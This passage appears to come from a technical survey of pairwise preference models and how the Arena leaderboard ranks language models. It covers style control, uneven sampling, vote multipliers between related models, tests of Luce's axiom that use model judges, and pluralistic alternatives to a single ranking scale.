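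They prove that no number of pairwise choices can identify the correlations. In the simplest case, every option on the menu has the same mean, so each pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are, as the train and the two buses did. Choices of the best of three options identify both the means and the correlations, apart from changes that affect no choice.

Collecting this information takes many choices, because any method that estimates an unrestricted set of correlations must include every pair of options in enough menus. For a thousand options, raters would need at least 166,500 different menus of three even if each pair appeared only once, whereas a few thousand pairs can be enough for the Bradley–Terry model. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give an upper limit on the number of choices their method needs, but it contains the factor γ⁻²⁴, where γ is the probability of the least likely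 ordering of any three options. Since γ cannot exceed 1/6, this factor is at least 10¹⁸, which makes the limit too large to help in choosing a realistic sample size.

In the experiments, each model was given a person's ranking of four options and predicted that person's choice between two others. On artificial data with equal means and strong correlations, the model trained on choices from three options was right 79% of the time. The standard logit model, which gives every person the same scores, was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

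The gains nearly vanished on real choices between films, jokes and kinds of sushi. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the two models had the same accuracy to the nearest percentage point. The correlated model was two points better in one of the other two and one point worse in the other. A correlated model trained only on pairs did worse than the logit model every time. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute the small gains to some options being much more popular than others. None of the data sets contained replies from a language model.

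Correlations can matter more when a system offers several options at once. Under the logit model, the best menu of two kinds of sushi was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which had the highest average values. Under the correlated model, it was sea urchin and tuna, because people who dislike one tend to like the other, so the menu included more people's favourites.

### The case for one scale

The simplest reply to these criticisms is that most options differ enough in general popularity for one scale to predict choices about as well as a more complicated model, and the sushi and film results support it. A single scale also needs few comparisons and can score a new reply without comparing it to another. When each option has its own score, each extra vote moves the scores in the expected direction.

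Cycles among majority preferences may also be rare. If three raters ranked three options at random, their majority choices would form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%. Real raters usually agree more than random ones, which should make cycles rarer, but a population that splits into three camps of similar size can produce one. A developer who expects few cycles has little reason to use a model that can represent them.

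But the five raters in the first example have no majority cycle, and the Bradley–Terry fit still contradicts their majority. A low rate of cycles therefore does not show that a single fitted scale represents the raters well. Neither do good predictions on average, because a model can predict most choices correctly while consistently getting a minority's preferences wrong. Comparing fitted and observed win rates for each pair would reveal where the fit contradicts the majority, but errors about a minority can be found only if the data record which rater made each choice.

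## Ranking language models from pairwise votes

A leaderboard gives each language model a single score based on many people's votes across many prompts. The best-known one started in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. Its scores could rank the models correctly and still give the wrong odds for a particular pair, so the ranking and the odds need separate tests.

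### From votes to scores

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the original method in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any prompt and receives replies from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one reply, or clicks "tie" or "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote them. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, on average fewer than three each.

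Arena first calculated Elo ratings. In December 2023 it switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once, which gives more precise estimates when the models do not change. Arena multiplies the fitted scores by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they look like chess ratings. On the Elo scale, a lead of 20 points means a win rate of 52.9%, and a lead of 100 points means 64%.

Chiang and colleagues calculated confidence intervals with "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. If it is wrong, the intervals show only how precisely the votes determine the best-fitting scores, so a narrow interval does not mean that the score predicts a language model's results against each opponent.

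The leaderboard now shows a range of possible ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole score intervals lie above its own. Its worst is the number of models, including itself, whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Arena calls two models tied if their ranges of ranks overlap, which can happen even when their scores clearly differ. Suppose X's interval is 1500 to 1510, Y's is 1490 to 1502 and Z's is 1480 to 1492. X could rank first or second and Z second or third, so Arena calls them tied, although X's whole interval is above Z's.

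LMArena's current software, published as Arena-Rank, still fits a Bradley–Terry model. Since July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site has also offered AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models based on its users' votes. These rankings depend on both the votes and how well the reward models predict new ones.

### Controlling for style

Voters may prefer a reply because it is longer or has more headings and lists. In August 2024 the site introduced style control, which adds measures of style to the fit. Fang and colleagues give a general formula for such additions:

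log-odds of i over j = s(i) − s(j) + Σ b(f) × (x(i, f) − x(j, f)).

Here x(i, f) measures feature f in model i's reply, and the weight b(f) is the same for all models. The sum runs over the features, and the fit estimates the weights together with the scores. LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the site at the time, used reply length and the counts of headers, bold passages and list elements as features.

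For example, suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.41, and A usually writes longer replies. If the difference in length accounts for 0.30 of the log-odds, A's style-controlled lead is 0.11, which would give a win rate of about 53% for replies of equal length.

Style control changed the order noticeably. Arena reports that GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. But the weights only measure an association between style and votes. A longer reply may win because it contains more useful information, and style control removes credit for that too. The plain scores are therefore better for predicting votes, while the style-controlled scores are better for estimating how much of a model's success comes from its style.

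### Uneven sampling

The site shows some pairs of models more often than others. In Chiang and colleagues' paper, the chance of showing a pair was proportional to how much one more vote would narrow its confidence interval. Other things being equal, a pair with 100 votes was therefore about 32 times as likely to appear as one with 1,000. The fit corrected for this uneven sampling by dividing each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair.

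Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues that documented uneven sampling on the site. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the current policy, which usually gives public models equal chances of appearing but raises the chances for new and leading models. According to the policy, reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever chances the site sets.

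Whether that claim holds depends on what the scores are supposed to estimate. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, sampling some pairs more often would affect only the precision of the scores, and reweighting would be unnecessary. If the model is wrong, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each pair is compared, as they did for the five raters in the previous section. Reweighting is then meant to estimate the scores that equal sampling of all pairs would give. It cannot supply votes for pairs that are never compared, such as a retired model and one released later. The scores it is meant to estimate also change when models join or leave, because each model then faces different opponents.

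A model with few votes also has an uncertain score. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before listing a model. Even if all 1,000 were against equally strong opponents whose scores were known exactly, the 95% interval would extend about 22 Elo points in each direction. Michigan Engineering (2025) reports a comparison of ranking systems in which Bradley–Terry was accurate only when every language model had a similar number of comparisons. Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is, gave the most consistent results. The uncertainty is a reason to look at the intervals as well as the scores, especially for new models.

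### Votes between related models

Language models come in families, so a leaderboard contains many near-copies. As the two recordings of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony illustrated, votes between near-copies should be more one-sided than their results against other opponents imply. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They classified each pair from public information about the models before looking at any votes, then fitted

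log-odds of i over j = k × (s(i) − s(j)),

where the multiplier k is 1 for unrelated models and has a separate value for each kind of related pair. On pairs of two, this is the nested logit model with k = 1/λ. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and one of 70% into 76%.

The table shows the multipliers with 95% intervals, leaving out ties and pairs with fewer than 50 decisive votes. The 2025 votes come from a smaller data set of 135,634 votes on 53 mostly newer models.

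| Relation | Example | 2023–24 votes | 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | GPT-4 from March and June 2023 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.23 (0.97–2.37) |
| Sizes in one generation | Llama 3 70B and 8B | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.21 (1.01–1.45) |
| Other models from one lab | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.16 (1.00–1.34) |

In the larger data set, the multiplier is higher for more closely related models. For example, the larger of the two Llama 3 models won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them, but their results against the same other models imply only 60.3%. Sampling error in the direct result is only about half a percentage point.

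The 2025 votes give weaker evidence in the same direction. With a lower limit of 30 decisive votes per pair, the three multipliers together differ significantly from 1 (p = 0.004), but each multiplier's interval includes 1 or comes very close to it. The two data sets are consistent, but the smaller one cannot show that the effects are equal.

Bakshi and colleagues also checked whether changes over time could explain the result, since the site often pairs a newly released model with its predecessor. The multipliers hardly changed when they gave each model a separate score for each week, and unrelated models released within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. The effect also remained when they let scores vary across 20 prompt topics.

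The treatment of ties matters more:

| Treatment of ties | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Davidson's model | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Half a win for each side, as Arena does | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

About 44% of votes between versions are ties, compared with 35% between unrelated models. When two models are nearly equal, counting ties as half-wins multiplies the log-odds by roughly the share of decisive votes. For versions, this would reduce the multiplier from 1.37 to 1.37 × 56/65 = 1.18, almost exactly the observed figure. So although versions tie more often, voters who do choose between them agree more on the winner.

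### What makes near-copies different

If shared features cancel out in a comparison, the effect should depend on how similar the two replies are. Bakshi and colleagues measured how similar the replies were in wording, formatting and meaning. In the 2025 data, each additional standard deviation of similarity in wording raised the multiplier by 12%. Once they had included similarity in wording, adding information about how the models were related barely improved the fit.

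In a set of votes from mid-2024, formatting was the best single predictor, and family relationships still improved the fit after the researchers included any of the text measures. Similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor than similarity of wording in both data sets. Surface similarity therefore seems to be part of the explanation, but its importance differs between data sets. These are only associations, since related models share training methods and may be good at the same prompts in addition to writing alike.

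Correlated noise in a random utility model can produce the multipliers, and so can differences in taste among voters. Suppose some voters like the way one lab's models write and others dislike it. These tastes affect how each of the lab's models does against other labs' models, but their effects mostly cancel out when two of the lab's own models are compared. We cannot tell from the votes whether this is the explanation or whether each voter ignores whatever two replies have in common.

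Ameli and colleagues had earlier modelled the correlations between language models without using information about their families. Their model can represent near-copies as pairs with little noise in the comparison, but it has to learn from the votes which pairs these are. In Bakshi and colleagues' tests on votes left out of the fit, its gains over the plain Bradley–Terry model were very small, and it did worse on pairs with no votes in the fit. On the 2023–24 votes, adding the six family parameters made it about as good as a simpler model with only those parameters.

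### The odds on new votes

The family corrections are useful only if they predict new votes. Bakshi and colleagues measured prediction error as the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the result that occurred. Treating the three possible results (a win for either side or a tie) as equally likely gives an error of 1.099 nats. The plain model's error was about 1.05, so individual votes are hard to predict.

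On a random fifth of the votes, the correction reduced the error by only 0.001 nats overall and 0.007 nats on votes between related models. Nearly all of the overall gain came from predicting ties better. The observed log-odds between related models were about 9% larger than the plain scores implied, and the multipliers alone reduced this gap to about 4%.

A stricter test fixed the multipliers using the 2023–24 votes and applied them to the 2025 models, whose scores came only from votes between unrelated models. The error in predicting the winner between related models fell by 0.00014 nats, but the 95% interval runs from an increase of 0.0029 to a decrease of 0.0017. The multipliers also made the odds between related models too one-sided. A single multiplier of about 1.11 for all related pairs would have fitted the new votes best.

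The transfer test therefore does not show that correcting the odds helps for new models. It was unlikely to show this because the gaps between related models are usually small, and when the gap is small, a 10% change in the log-odds moves the win rate by only about one percentage point.

### The order of the leaderboard

The correction hardly affects the order. On the 2023–24 votes, models moved by 2.2 Elo points on average and by no more than 8. No two versions or sizes of a model changed places, and the rank correlation with the plain leaderboard was 0.9999. About 89% of votes were between unrelated models, so votes between related models have little influence on the scores. On the 2025 votes, a correction based on the similarity of the replies moved some models by up to 21 points.

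A user choosing among models from different labs can therefore ignore the effect. It matters more to a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one, because the leaderboard puts that win rate too close to 50%. In simulations from the fitted model, about 260 decisive votes between the two versions gave an estimate of the win rate with a typical error of 3 percentage points. With votes against other opponents, the error for comparisons between versions or sizes stayed at about 2.5 points however many votes the developer collected. Comparing the two versions directly is therefore better if the developer can collect enough votes to bring the error below that level.

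### Three replies and four model judges

Votes between two replies can test only the product rule, so Bakshi and colleagues tested Luce's axiom separately, with language models as judges. Eight models answered 200 prompts from the Arena data. Four other models then chose the best of two or three replies, making 138,400 judgments in total. The researchers varied the order of the replies to limit position bias.

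Each menu contained replies from model S, an unrelated model T, and a third model, which was either a relative of S or an unrelated model about as strong as that relative. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of choosing T over S should be the same in both cases. If a relative of S takes votes mainly from S, as the second bus does from the first, those odds should be higher when the relative is on the menu.

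The table gives the shift in the log-odds of T over S when the relative replaces the unrelated model, with 95% intervals. The first column gives the shift calculated from the combined choices for all prompts. The second gives the average of the shifts calculated separately for each prompt.

| Judge | All prompts combined | Within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | +0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) | +0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) |
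| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.13 (0.06 to 0.21) | +0.12 (0.02 to 0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.08 (−0.03 to 0.16) | −0.04 (−0.15 to 0.08) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.07 (−0.04 to 0.18) | −0.10 (−0.25 to 0.06) |
| Average | +0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) | +0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) |

The combined choices clearly violate constant odds, but this could happen even if the choices on each prompt obeyed Luce's rule. Suppose S and its relative both have strength 3 on half the prompts and 1/3 on the other half, while T and the unrelated model always have strength 1. On each prompt, the odds of T over S are the same whichever third reply is offered. Over all prompts, however, T gets 37% of the choices and S gets 31% when the third reply comes from the relative. When it comes from the unrelated model, T gets 31% and S gets 37%.

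This is the same mechanism as in the mixture of commuters with different tastes, with prompts in place of people. The judges' choices suggest that this mechanism contributes to the combined shift. Related models tended to do well on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.35 between two versions' win rates across prompts, compared with 0.09 for unrelated models.

Luce's axiom applies to a fixed set of options, but a model writes a different reply to each prompt. The combined result therefore shows that one strength per model cannot predict choices from larger menus across many prompts. It does not show that a judge violates the axiom when choosing among particular replies, which the results within prompts test more directly. The average shift within prompts could be zero or as large as 0.09, so these results neither confirm nor refute the axiom for the four judges as a group, although two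 of the judges do show a violation.

A nested logit model did not fully explain the judges' choices either. For three of the four judges, its parameters, fitted to pairwise choices, predicted choices among three replies worse than Luce's rule did. A multiplier that corrects the odds between two models therefore does not reliably predict how they would share votes when judges choose among more replies.

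Evidence from people is even more limited. In the PRISM data set, 1,396 people rated up to four replies at a time. Ratings of related models' replies rose and fell together more than those of unrelated models. But people's choices clearly showed the shift predicted by the two-bus example only for Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

### Summaries from the same policy

Training data for reward models often pair two replies from the same policy to the same prompt, which are about as similar as two replies can be. If votes between them are also unusually decisive, the Bradley–Terry loss would mis-scale the differences between their rewards.

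Bakshi and colleagues looked for this effect in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries. They estimated a multiplier of 1.17 for two summaries by the same policy (95% interval 1.08 to 1.24). But fitting the two parts of the data separately gave only 1.02 and 1.08, and both intervals included 1. The combined estimate is higher than either, which suggests that differences between the parts influence it. Comparisons also became less decisive as the summaries became more alike, the opposite of the pattern in the Arena votes. Bakshi and colleagues call the result inconclusive, so the effect on leaderboards may not carry over to reward models.

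### Differences that voters do not notice

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, also gives each pair its own multiplier, but uses it to measure how much attention voters give to the difference between the two replies. An even split in the votes can mean that the replies are equally good, or that one contains a serious error that few voters notice.

If voters' attention varies between pairs, a Bradley–Terry fit can rank a worse option above a better one. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. Voters choose A over each of the others 60% of the time, but they choose B over C 88% of the time because C's flaws are much easier to see next to B. The majority chooses the better option in every pair, yet the fit ranks B first, as it did for the five raters in the previous section. Those raters produced nearly the same win rates because they wanted different things, so it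 is impossible to tell from votes alone whether voters disagree or overlook something.

Bakshi and colleagues point out that limited attention predicts less decisive votes between models that are hard to tell apart, but votes between near-copies are actually more decisive. Limited attention may still be compatible with this result, because voters who notice no difference between near-copies may call a tie, leaving mostly votes from people who did notice one. The higher rate of ties between related models fits this explanation but does not prove it.

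Xing tested whether any set of scores could explain 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 74 pairs of models. The test compares each pair's observed log-odds with the closest ones that scores can produce. The scores left 4.2% of the variation unexplained, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulated votes that followed the Bradley–Terry model. Fewer than 1% of the simulations had an unexplained share that large. But the result was not statistically significant when ties were counted as half-wins (p = 0.06). Differences between prompts or voters could also cause the misfit, so the test is evidence against a single scale but not specifically for limited attention.

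Response times could help separate close comparisons from overlooked differences. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference. It is unknown whether the same holds for people reading long replies, because a slow vote might just mean the replies took longer to read.

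### Voters who want different models

Even a leaderboard with accurate odds for every pair can leave a large group of users without a model they like near the top. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models. In one population, 60% of users rank the models from A to F and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. In a second population, users are split among ten different rankings, chosen so that every pair of models has the same win rate as in the first.

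The Bradley–Terry model ranks the models from A to F in both cases. If each user tries the top three, everyone in the second population tries their favourite, but 40% of users in the first try only the three models they like least. As with the types of rater in the previous section, pooled pairwise votes cannot distinguish the two populations.

Haghtalab and colleagues therefore propose a condition called local stability. A list of the top k models is locally stable if no more than 1/k of users prefer any single model outside the list to every model on it. In the first population, 40% of users prefer F to all of the top three, more than the one third allowed. Moving F into the top three would satisfy the condition, although F loses to every other model by 60% to 40%.

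To see whether real preferences might cause this problem, they simulated users from 2025 Arena votes, with 20 models and a separate typical ranking for each of 20 categories of prompts. When users stayed close to the typical rankings, the Bradley–Terry order violated local stability for the top four and top five. With more variation, it violated local stability only for the top five, and with the most variation there were no violations. Their two alternative methods satisfied the condition in every case. However, the simulation assumed that each user has one fixed ranking of the models, while a real user may prefer one model for writing and another for programming.

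The mathematical guarantee for the main method is too weak to explain its success in the simulation. With the best setting, it limits the share of dissatisfied users to roughly 64/k for a list of k models, which exceeds 100% for any list shorter than 64. The method needs many comparisons from each user and chooses the next pair based on earlier answers. Arena's early voters averaged fewer than three votes each, so the site would have to collect many more votes from each person to use the method.
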